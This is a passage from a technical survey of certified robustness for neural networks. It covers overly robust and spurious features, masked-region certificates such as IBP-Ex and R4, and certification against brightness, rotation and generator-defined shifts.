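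For each handwritten digit, their algorithm searches the dataset for a similar-looking digit of another class and shifts or rotates it slightly to improve the match. It then moves the original towards this second digit as far as the perturbation limit allows. The researchers made 100 images this way with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 and edited 50 more by hand. They asked 40 people to label samples of these images mixed with ordinary digits. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

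The certified network had a proven accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatic images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it was based on the original labels, even when the changed image showed a different digit.

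A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it can turn a black pixel and a white one into similar greys. Certificates for photographs cover much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 to 32/255 altered what people saw in CIFAR-10 images. The certified networks discussed earlier use radii of 2/255 and 8/255. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, while the largest certified radius in the earlier comparison is 3. The experiment therefore doesn't show that current certificates for photographs cover changes that alter an image's correct label.

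However, the insensitivity to changes in the core features can extend beyond the radius used in training. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained digit classifiers with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. These classifiers did worse than an undefended network on images altered, within limits of 0.3 and above, so that their true label changed. Even training with limits below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to such images.

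Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how a network can be this insensitive and still do well on test data. One feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the label. A second, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label in nearly all the collected data but is almost unrelated to it in general. If a classifier uses only the second feature, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99 can alter its answer. If the two features agree in 95% of the data, this classifier has a certified accuracy of about 95% at that radius. A classifier that uses the first feature can't be certified beyond 0.5.

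Tramèr and colleagues call the second feature overly robust. Such features exist because data collection leaves out many of the inputs on which the correlation would fail. A possible remedy is to vary these features during training, which they tried by rotating and shifting the digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on images altered so that their correct label changed, but those trained with large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

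Another remedy would be to use a distance measure under which images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels. But this measure could be used to classify every image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example, so finding it is as hard as the original classification task.

### The non-robust-features account

There is also an argument that robust training should reduce reliance on spurious features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can change. People do not notice these patterns or use them to recognise images. If this is right, training a network to resist attacks should make it rely on features closer to those people use.

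In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that a network assigned them to other classes, then relabelled them with those classes. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. But a new network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well, so the tiny alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. In another experiment, a network given ordinary training on images containing mainly robust features had some resistance to attacks.

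The two views are closer than they seem, because a feature can be robust or fragile whether or not it is part of what the label means.

| | Hard to change within the ball | Easy to change within the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | overall shape of a bird | fine detail of its feathers |
| Spurious feature | a large lake, a strong tint | an imperceptible texture |

Robust training discourages networks from using fragile features in both rows. A network that relied on an imperceptible texture may improve, but one that relied on feather detail may start relying on the lake instead. The effect on shortcut failures therefore depends on the perturbation set and on which features are in the training data.

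The views conflict only if someone claims that all adversarial weakness comes from spurious features, so that fixing one problem fixes the other. The tint experiment contradicts this claim, because a stronger spurious correlation made the networks harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from those blamed for adversarial weakness. Their benchmarks mostly measure reliance on visible backgrounds and would not detect a drop in reliance on imperceptible patterns.

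Other researchers question whether non-robust features are separate from meaningful ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, robust training would remove useful information about the object along with the artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all, since a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images.

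Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. Removing such a blind spot would make a network more robust without changing how much it relies on the background.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition instead. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere and an attacker can exploit the interference. Adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced this result and found that adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary models do. If larger networks behave the same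 way, it matters a great deal which features they keep, and robust training does not favour the features of a bird over those of a lake.

### Direct evidence from certified networks

Most of this evidence comes from adversarial training. Certified training imposes stricter limits on a network and usually lowers clean accuracy further, so its effect on shortcuts could be larger or different in kind.

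*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) is the most detailed study of the features that certificates rely on. Its method starts with a completed proof and removes neurons from the last hidden layer as long as the verifier can still prove the property. Few neurons usually remain. For a certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons in that layer, an average of 4.3 was enough at a radius of 2/255.

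Banerjee and colleagues then mapped which pixels most affect the leading neuron by averaging its gradient over 100 random points in the perturbation set. They counted background pixels as spurious and object pixels as meaningful. In ordinarily trained networks, the neuron responded to parts of both. CROWN-IBP is a form of certified training that combines interval bounds with CROWN. In networks trained with it, the neuron was insensitive to most of the background but also to some meaningful parts of the object. Networks trained with a mixture of adversarial and certified training gave the clearest maps of the object.

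This result appears to contradict the view that certificates favour backgrounds, but the test is too weak to settle the matter. The maps were compared by eye, and only for selected images. The background of a handwritten digit is plain black, so it contains no alternative cue such as a lake. Small gradients can also add up to a large effect. If 2,000 background values each have a weight of 0.001, changing one by 0.2 moves the score by only 0.0002, but changing all of them by 0.2 in the same direction moves it by 0.4.

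*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared networks from several certified training methods on handwritten digits with 15 corruptions absent from their training. Certified training often did much better than ordinary training, but it failed under brightness changes. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not reliably more accurate on the corrupted images. A certificate at one radius is therefore a poor guide to robustness against other changes, even those that leave the link between features and labels intact.

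In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average certified radius for randomized smoothing, counting misclassified images as zero. On ImageNet, it fell from 0.600 on clean images to 0.385 on images with fine-grained corruptions such as noise, and to 0.155 on images with fog, frost and other changes that vary smoothly across the image. Training on noisy images apparently teaches a network to tolerate fine-grained changes much better than broad ones. This fits the idea that the network relies on coarse features, though those features could belong to the object as well as to the background.

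Smoothing also affects some classes much more than others. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 was 67% accurate on cats and 92% on automobiles. With σ = 1, accuracy was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) likewise finds that both smoothing and adversarial training have high errors on cats and dogs and low errors on cars and ships. Ships usually appear on water, and this background might help the classifier recognise them despite the noise, but their large, simple shapes could have the same effect.

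None of these studies trains a certified network on data with a known spurious correlation and then breaks the correlation. A direct test could train certified networks on Waterbirds at several radii and compare their worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary networks that have the same average accuracy. Until someone does this, the claim that certified training increases reliance on shortcuts rests on linear theory and on results from adversarial training, which are much clearer for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞.

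Models A and B already prove that certificates can miss shortcuts, so no such experiment is needed to show it. The example also shows that the choice of perturbation set can change which models have certificates. If the core feature stays fixed at 1 and only the spurious feature varies, from −4 to 4, model B has a certificate and model A does not.

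## Certifying that a network ignores features marked as irrelevant

Certificates for small perturbations may miss shortcuts only because they cover the wrong inputs. In that case, the proof techniques can stay the same and only the perturbation set has to change, so that it fixes the core features and lets the irrelevant ones vary widely. This requires a mask m for each image, with m = 1 for every pixel that is irrelevant to the label and m = 0 for all others. A person can draw the masks, or a program can if the spurious feature is easy to detect. The perturbation set is then the box

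[x − κm, x + κm],

in which each marked pixel value can change by up to κ and the rest of the image stays the same. An ordinary norm ball has to be small because large changes can alter the correct label. Here the core pixels never change, so κ could be large enough to replace the whole background.

### Why penalising gradients is not enough

An earlier use of masks involved no perturbations. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised a network for being sensitive to marked pixels. They minimised

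cross-entropy + λ Σ_j (m_j ∂/∂x_j Σ_k log p_k(x))² + weight decay,

where p_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k, and weight decay is a penalty on the squared weights. They preferred this to perturbing the marked pixels because nobody has to decide which perturbations make sense.

One test of the penalty used Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4 by 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y for digit y, so it reveals the label. In the test set, the shade is random. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits but only 55% on Decoy-MNIST. When trained with the penalty and a mask marking each square as irrelevant, it matched its accuracy on the ordinary digits.

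The penalty acts only at the training images, and a network can be flat there while still depending on the spurious feature. Take the two linear classifiers from the previous section, where the input is a core feature and a spurious feature s. Model A gives each a weight of 0.5, and model B uses only the core feature. Now add a model C with the output

ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1) − 1.

This equals 1 for every s above 1 and −1 for every s below −1. If s is always 4 or −4 in the training data, model C's gradient is zero at every training input, so its gradient penalty is zero even though it uses only the spurious feature. Model A has a nonzero penalty, even though it uses the core feature a little.

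The next table shows each model's lowest output when only s changes from its value in the input (1, 4), by at most κ. The correct label is positive, so a positive number means that a certificate exists.

| κ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |

With κ = 8, the box includes the flipped value s = −4, and only model B is certified. With κ = 2, all three models are. The mask alone is therefore not enough, and a certificate over too narrow a range has the same weakness as the gradient penalty.

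In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) observed the same problem in a trained network. They fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary was vertical near the training points but curved between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened it. Their analysis of Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of smooth functions, suggests that when the gradient is zero only at the training points, the whole function must be very smooth for the remaining dependence on the irrelevant feature to be small. But this smoothing also limits how sharply the function can respond to the core feature.

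### Interval training on the marked pixels

Heo and colleagues' own method, IBP-Ex, is interval training with the masked box in place of the usual ball. The loss for one image is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α ℓ(f̃(x), y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and f̃(x) stands for the pessimistic scores that the interval bounds give over the box. In the toy example, this produced a nearly vertical boundary without any weight decay.

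Heo and colleagues also tried PGD-Ex, which replaces the interval bound with an attack restricted to the marked pixels, and combined each method with the gradient penalty. They used three main datasets:

- **Digits.** Their version of Decoy-MNIST is harder than the original. One half of each image contains the digit and the other a simple colour cue that gives away the label, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test set, the cue belongs to a randomly chosen wrong digit.
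- **Plant leaves.** The network has to decide whether a leaf is healthy or infected, but the nutrient solution behind it also predicts the answer. No photographs from outside the laboratory were available, so the researchers replaced the background of ordinary test images with the average pixel value of the training set.
- **Skin lesions.** The ISIC data contain 2,282 images of cancerous lesions and 19,372 of benign ones. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and the cancerous ones have none. The test images are a random sample of the same data, so the shortcut shows up only when the groups are compared.

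The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. For digits and leaves, the groups are the classes, because the researchers had already broken the correlation in the test set.

| Training | Digits | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 54.8 ± 1.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
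| PGD-Ex | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.7 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

Perturbing the marked pixels clearly helped, but training with the certified bound (IBP-Ex) worked no better than training with the attack (PGD-Ex). IBP-Ex was faster, though, taking 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on the skin lesion data, compared with 4.9 times for PGD-Ex.

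In the skin lesion task, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 68.4% with IBP-Ex, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 67.7%. These figures vary by several points between runs. Still, a network that misses more cancers is not obviously better for patients, even if accuracy on its worst group has improved.

The data also include no cancerous lesions with a patch next to them, which is the most dangerous case. A network that treats the patch as a sign of a benign lesion would misclassify these lesions, but worst-group accuracy on this test set can't detect the error.

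### Many irrelevant features

On the digits, IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty each stayed below 50% alone but reached 95% when combined. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant pixels, which make up half of each image and all reveal the label. They illustrate the difficulty with a regression that predicts a number y from D irrelevant features and one core feature. In the training data, every irrelevant feature equals y, while the core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/K.

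Suppose training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. Each of them is then a measurement of y with variance 1, and the core feature is a measurement with variance 1/K. The best linear prediction weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are

1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the core feature.

With K = 10, the core feature's weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature, 0.5 if there are ten and 0.01 if there are 1,000. The noise makes each irrelevant feature less reliable, but it averages out over many features.

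This result applies to training with random noise, which Heo and colleagues call Avg-Ex and which reached a worst-group accuracy of only 19.5% on the digits. It doesn't apply to worst-case perturbations. In the example with 1,000 features, random noise shifts the prediction by a standard deviation of only 0.03, but moving all the irrelevant features by κ in the same direction shifts it by 0.99κ. Spreading the weight over more features does not reduce this worst-case shift, and the interval bound computes it exactly for a linear model. The weak result of IBP-Ex on the digits must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is that interval bounds become looser in a deep network as more inputs vary, which makes training harder.

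### Bounding the gradient over the masked region

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025) combined the two ideas in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient that the marked pixels can have anywhere in the box:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ κ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Model C would pay this penalty if κ were larger than 3, because the box would then reach the slope between its two flat parts.

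A bound on the gradient also gives a Lipschitz certificate for the marked pixels. If the norm of the margin's gradient with respect to these pixels is at most δ throughout the box, the prediction is certified for changes to them of Euclidean size r whenever μ(x) > δr. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound with an extra term. Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, which is not true in general. The simpler bound above doesn't need this assumption.

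Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random points in the box, Adv-R4 searches with an attack, and Cert-R4 computes an upper bound with intervals. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this interval method, which extends interval arithmetic to the backward pass that computes the gradient. The forward pass bounds each ReLU's input. If the bounds allow the ReLU to be either on or off, its slope is in [0, 1]; otherwise, its slope is exactly 0 or 1. The backward pass then multiplies all these slopes by the weights, layer by layer.

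In model C, the gradient is the slope of the first ReLU minus the slope of the second. With κ = 2 around s = 4, both slopes are 1, so the gradient is 0. With κ = 8, each slope can be 0 or 1, so the interval for the gradient is [−1, 1]. This bound is sound, but it is loose because the true gradient is never negative.

The objective concerns how large the gradient can be, but the formulas that Ghitu and colleagues give for the three versions measure how far it can move from its value at x. For a linear network this distance is zero, whatever weight the network gives to the spurious feature, so Model A would incur no penalty. A bound on the gradient itself must also include its size at x.

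The comparison below uses the original kind of Decoy-MNIST, with a small square in a corner, and the skin-lesion and leaf datasets. It again shows worst-group accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
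| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Cert-R4 was clearly ahead only on Decoy-MNIST. On the skin lesions, Rand-R4, which uses random sampling, was the best method. It beat Cert-R4 by nearly seven points, and Cert-R4 was level with the older combination of IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty. On the leaves, Cert-R4 led Adv-R4 by less than Adv-R4's spread between runs, although Cert-R4 was much more consistent. Rand-R4 was one of the least reliable methods there.

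The case for R4 over IBP-Ex rests on experiments, because the theoretical argument from Ghitu and colleagues depends on a loose bound. For a linear model with k irrelevant features, they bound the norm of the irrelevant weights by √k τ/‖ε‖ under IBP-Ex and by τ under R4, where τ measures how well training succeeded and ε is the perturbation. The factor √k arises because their proof perturbs one feature at a time. If all k features move together by up to κ each, as IBP-Ex allows, a change in output of at most τ limits the sum of the absolute weights to τ/κ. Their Euclidean norm is no larger than that sum, so the bound holds without the factor √k.

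### Bounds used in training and certificates for test images

All the accuracies in these two tables are ordinary ones, measured on one version of each test image. The training loss uses the certified bounds to push the network towards ignoring the marked pixels. Neither paper reports certified accuracy, which would require verifying the trained network on each test image and its mask.

In images of benign lesions with a patch, Heo and colleagues replaced the patch with the image's mean colour. The accuracy of the IBP-Ex network fell from 98.5% to 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points between runs. PGD-Ex fell further, from 99.0% to 62.2%. If the mask covers the whole patch, the altered image lies in the box whenever κ is large enough to allow any colour. Certified accuracy over that box can't exceed accuracy on any single image in it, so for these lesions it would be at most 81.6%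 on average. Interval training made the network less dependent on the patch, but many of its predictions still changed when the patch was removed.

Ghitu and colleagues report one certified quantity for the trained networks, the average width of the interval for the gradient at marked pixels. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4 reduced this width from 497 to 0.93, which was about 2% of the width for core pixels. On the leaves, it fell from 4,011 to 89, but that was still 91% of the width for core pixels. On the skin lesions, the ordinary network had a smaller width than the Cert-R4 network (0.42 versus 0.90), although it was about 20 points worse on its worst group.

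These widths are a poor measure of reliance on the spurious feature. A linear model has a width of zero even if it uses only the background, and a network that has learned very little also has a small width. When Ghitu and colleagues changed the depth of the networks, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R4 dropped rapidly while the width stayed close to zero.

Certified accuracy should be feasible to compute for Decoy-MNIST, because the square covers 16 of 784 pixels and Ghitu and colleagues' network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs. A complete verifier could check each test image while allowing those 16 pixels to take any values from black to white. High certified accuracy would be a certificate against this shortcut for every shade of the square and every other pattern inside it.

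### What limits the range of the perturbation

The range κ has to be wide to be useful. When Heo and colleagues varied it for PGD-Ex on their digits, worst-group accuracy was 13.6% at κ = 0.1, little better than with ordinary training. It rose to 40.1% at κ = 1 and 52.8% at κ = 2, but fell at κ = 5.

Loose bounds make IBP-Ex difficult to train, which limits how large κ can be in practice. Heo and colleagues searched values of κ from 0.01 to 2 and usually took the largest one for which training converged. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which values allow training to converge, not on how much backgrounds actually vary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, κ = 1 covers every possible background, while κ = 0.01 covers only changes too faint to see.

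Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. On Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with marked core and spurious regions, both papers used a pretrained ResNet-18, and neither applied interval methods. Ghitu and colleagues explain that interval bounds scale poorly to networks of this size and to the language model BERT. They also mention large masks as a reason Cert-R4 gained less on the leaf dataset than on others.

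The uncertified versions did run on the larger networks. On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5, out of a maximum of 100, with no loss of accuracy. This score compares the network's robustness to noise on spurious regions with its robustness to noise on core regions.

In the BERT experiment, the researchers added the word "spielberg" to every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training and 83.0% with Adv-R4, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. If the only permitted change is to swap one of these words for the other, a proof would not need intervals, because running the network on both versions of a review covers the whole perturbation set.

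Better verifiers would relax the limits due to loose bounds, but certificates for different images could still conflict. Suppose one image has a waterbird on the left and a masked background on the right, while a second has a masked background on the left and a landbird on the right. If the marked pixels can take any value, both boxes contain a picture of the two birds side by side. The first certificate would require the classifier to label this picture "waterbird" and the second "landbird", so no classifier that receives only the picture can have correct certificates for both images. The same conflict arises in Heo and colleagues' digits, where the two halves swap places, once κ is large enough to turn the colour cue into a digit. It doesn't arise for small decoys in the corners of centred digits, where Cert-R4 did best.

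### Missing and faulty masks

Drawing a mask for every image is laborious, so methods that need fewer masks are more practical. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on Decoy-MNIST, removing masks from training images had almost no effect on Cert-R4 until no masks were left. Reducing the number of images along with the masks lowered Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

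The other methods initially appeared just as insensitive to missing masks, because their accuracy on Decoy-MNIST hardly depended on the share of images with masks when weight decay was fixed at its best value. Weight decay seems to have produced much of the benefit that earlier research had credited to the masks. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset and failed without masks, which is better evidence that the masks themselves had an effect.

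Errors in the masks did more damage than gaps. When Ghitu and colleagues enlarged, shrank, shifted and misplaced the masks, enlarging did the most harm, because a mask that extends over the digit trains the network to ignore part of what defines the label. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially when the marked region was large. Shrinking had little effect on accuracy, but it would weaken a certificate, because the uncovered part of the square stays fixed and can still reveal the label.

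Even an accurate mask covers only the shortcut that someone has marked. Heo and colleagues note that the benign lesions with patches also tend to appear at a smaller scale, and masking the patch does not remove this difference. Similarly, a mask over the metal token in the chest X-rays would leave that shortcut almost intact.

Certifying a prediction for a new patient also requires a mask for that patient's image. But if a reliable mask is available, it is simpler to paint the marked region grey before classification. The prediction then can't depend on what was there, for any network and any κ, and the two-bird conflict disappears because the mask shows which bird to classify. This approach still relies on the program that draws the mask, which may make mistakes on unusual backgrounds. Masked certificates are more useful for testing a network before deployment. With masks for the test set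 alone, certified accuracy would estimate how often a network that isn't given masks ignores the marked region.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) rejects classification from the foreground alone because it would need reliable masks and extra computation for every new image. It uses masks only in training. A detector finds the object, a generator fills the hole left by removing it, and the program pastes the object onto a background from another image. The program picks the type of background at random, which breaks the correlation between background and label. Because the generator has replaced the background's original object, the new picture doesn't contain a second bird with a competing label. The network trains on complete and fairly realistic backgrounds instead of a box of arbitrary pixel values, but it sees only a finite sample of them,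 so the training gives no proof for backgrounds outside that sample.

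## Certifying changes of appearance with transformations and generative models

A masked box contains every possible pattern of pixel values in the marked region, and most of these patterns look like no real background. Realistic changes of appearance form a much smaller set, and a few numbers can often describe them, such as an angle for a rotation or an offset for a change in brightness. A certificate can then cover a range of these numbers, which allows changes to the image that are very large in ℓ2 distance. For example, a small brightness offset of 0.2, added to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image, moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 78, while the largest ImageNet radius in the earlier comparison is 3.

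### Transformations with a known formula

In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) found that random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. They address this with randomized smoothing over the transformation's parameter. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a transformation with parameter α. The smoothed classifier draws random parameters ε, classifies each φ(x, ε) and returns the most common class.

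The proof depends on what happens when an attacker transforms the image first. Successive brightness changes simply add up:

φ(φ(x, α), ε) = φ(x, α + ε).

The attack therefore moves the centre of the noise from 0 to α, just as a pixel perturbation moves the centre of Gaussian pixel noise. With standard deviation σ and vote share p, the same argument certifies every brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this bound is 0.47, however many pixels the image has. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Blur, contrast changes, and image shifts with suitable edge padding are all resolvable.

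The best noise depends on the transformation. Blurring an image again can only make it blurrier, so the noise doesn't need negative values. If blur is measured by its squared width, exponential noise with mean s certifies every additional blur below s ln(1/(2 − 2p)). At p = 0.99 this bound is 3.9s, while the Gaussian formula with the same standard deviation would give 2.3s.

Smoothing over a parameter can certify against some shortcuts. In the tint experiment described earlier, images in some classes had 0.25 added to the red channel, and the rest had 0.25 added to the green. Adding an offset to each channel is a resolvable transformation with three parameters, as long as no values are cut off at 0 or 1. Turning a red tint into a green one changes these parameters by a Euclidean distance of 0.35. With σ = 0.25, a vote share of 93% gives a radius of 0.37, so swapping the tint provably does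 not change the smoothed classifier's prediction. A classifier that used only the tint could never get this certificate, because its prediction changes halfway between the two tints.

### Why rotation is harder

A digital image has values only at grid points, so a program that rotates it must interpolate between neighbouring pixels. As a result, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different image from rotating it once by 30 degrees. The noisy copies of a rotated image are therefore not rotated copies of the original, so the argument for brightness does not apply to rotation.

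*TSS* solves this problem by covering the range of angles with small ℓ2 balls:

1. Rotate the image by N angles spread evenly over the range.
2. Certify each rotated image with Gaussian pixel noise, and let R be the smallest radius.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N images.

If all N predictions agree and M is less than R, the certificate covers every angle. For the third step, Li and colleagues measure distances at many intermediate angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the distance can grow between those angles.

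In 2021, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for all rotations within ±30 degrees. Li and colleagues describe it as the first non-trivial result of its kind on a dataset of that size.

The method needs much more computation as the number of parameters grows. Suppose that rotating an image by one degree moves it by an ℓ2 distance of 10 and that R is 1.16. Covering 60 degrees then takes about 260 rotated images, each with its own noisy copies. A second parameter that needs equally fine sampling would raise the number to about 67,000, and a background has far more than two parameters. Rotation also turns the bird and the lake together, so it leaves the link between them intact.

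### Learning the perturbation set from pairs

No simple formula turns a clear street into a foggy one, but people can collect pictures of both. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g(x, z) on pairs consisting of an ordinary image x and a shifted version x̃. The latent code z is a list of numbers that selects the change. The learned perturbation set is

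S(x) = {g(x, μ(x) + uσ(x)) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε},

where two further outputs of the model, μ(x) and σ(x), set the centre and scale of the codes for each image.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder maps both images of a pair to a distribution over codes. A second network computes a distribution from x alone, and the generator rebuilds x̃ from x and a code. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt image and differences between the two distributions. Wong and Kolter prove that if both penalties are small enough, some code within a bounded radius produces an image close to x̃, so the set contains a good approximation of the real change. The theorem doesn't show that every other image in the set has the same correct label.

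Wong and Kolter tested the method on twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as fog and blur, and found an average approximation error of 0.005 on test images. If this is a mean squared error, which is the measure they suggest, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. This error is larger than the ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 that certified networks usually cover, so a proof about the generated image may not hold for the real one.

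Wong and Kolter chose values of the radius ε from the latent codes of real corrupted images. A quarter of the codes lay within 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. At the largest radius, a network trained against attacks on the latent code kept 55.6% accuracy under such attacks, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary network and 20.6% for one trained against ℓ2 pixel attacks. These accuracies are empirical, but Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates by adding Gaussian noise to the code and taking a vote among the resulting predictions. The dimension used in these certificates is the number of latent coordinates rather than the number of pixels.

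### Proofs that pass through a generator

Deterministic verifiers can also handle learned sets. For a fixed image, the generator is a set of extra layers in front of the classifier, and the verifier's input is the code. Verification is difficult because the generated images form a strongly curved set.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image and considered every code on the line segment between the two codes. The generator turns these codes into pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. Any convex set that contains all these pictures also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the first and last, which doesn't look like a real face. A classifier may give any answer for that average, so a verifier that encloses the pictures in one convex shape is unlikely to prove anything. Two such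 verifiers proved nothing in a similar test on handwritten digits.

The paper's method, ApproxLine, follows the line itself. A linear layer maps a line segment to another segment, and a ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron's sign changes, producing a chain of segments. When the chain gets too long, ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with interval boxes. This worked for a generator and an attribute detector with nearly 100,000 neurons in total.

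In one test, Mirman and colleagues moved a photograph's code in the direction that adds a moustache. They proved that 30 of the detector's 40 outputs, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole line. The "no beard" output was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. This is close to a certificate against a spurious attribute, though only for one photograph and one way of adding a moustache. The result also depends on the generator, because all the outputs would have stayed the same if it had produced the same face at every point on the line.

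*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the shape of these paths during training with an extra loss term, which encourages the generator to map a code between two others to an image between the two corresponding images.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, certify a whole ball of codes instead of a line. They use generators of the kind that Wong and Kolter proposed and verify that the classifier f satisfies

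f(g(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) = y for every ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

Their generators compute each pixel value with a final sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 of them. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid stays curved no matter how many times the verifier splits its input range.

The solution is to start with a rough approximation of each sigmoid and refine it only where it leads to false violations. The verifier first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If these bounds are enough for a proof, it stops. Otherwise, it finds a violation and checks whether the sigmoid values in it match the true function. Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges from 0 to 4. The lower line then passes through 0.74 at an input of 2, where the true value is 0.88, so a violation that relies on a value of 0.75 there is spurious. The verifier replaces the lower line with two segments that meet the curve at 2, which rules out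 the false value, and tries again. It corrects at most 30 sigmoids in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

For one CIFAR-10 classifier and a fog generator, the largest radius the verifier could prove averaged 0.219 with linear bounds alone, 0.273 with branch and bound, and 0.287 with the corrections added. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each.

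| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
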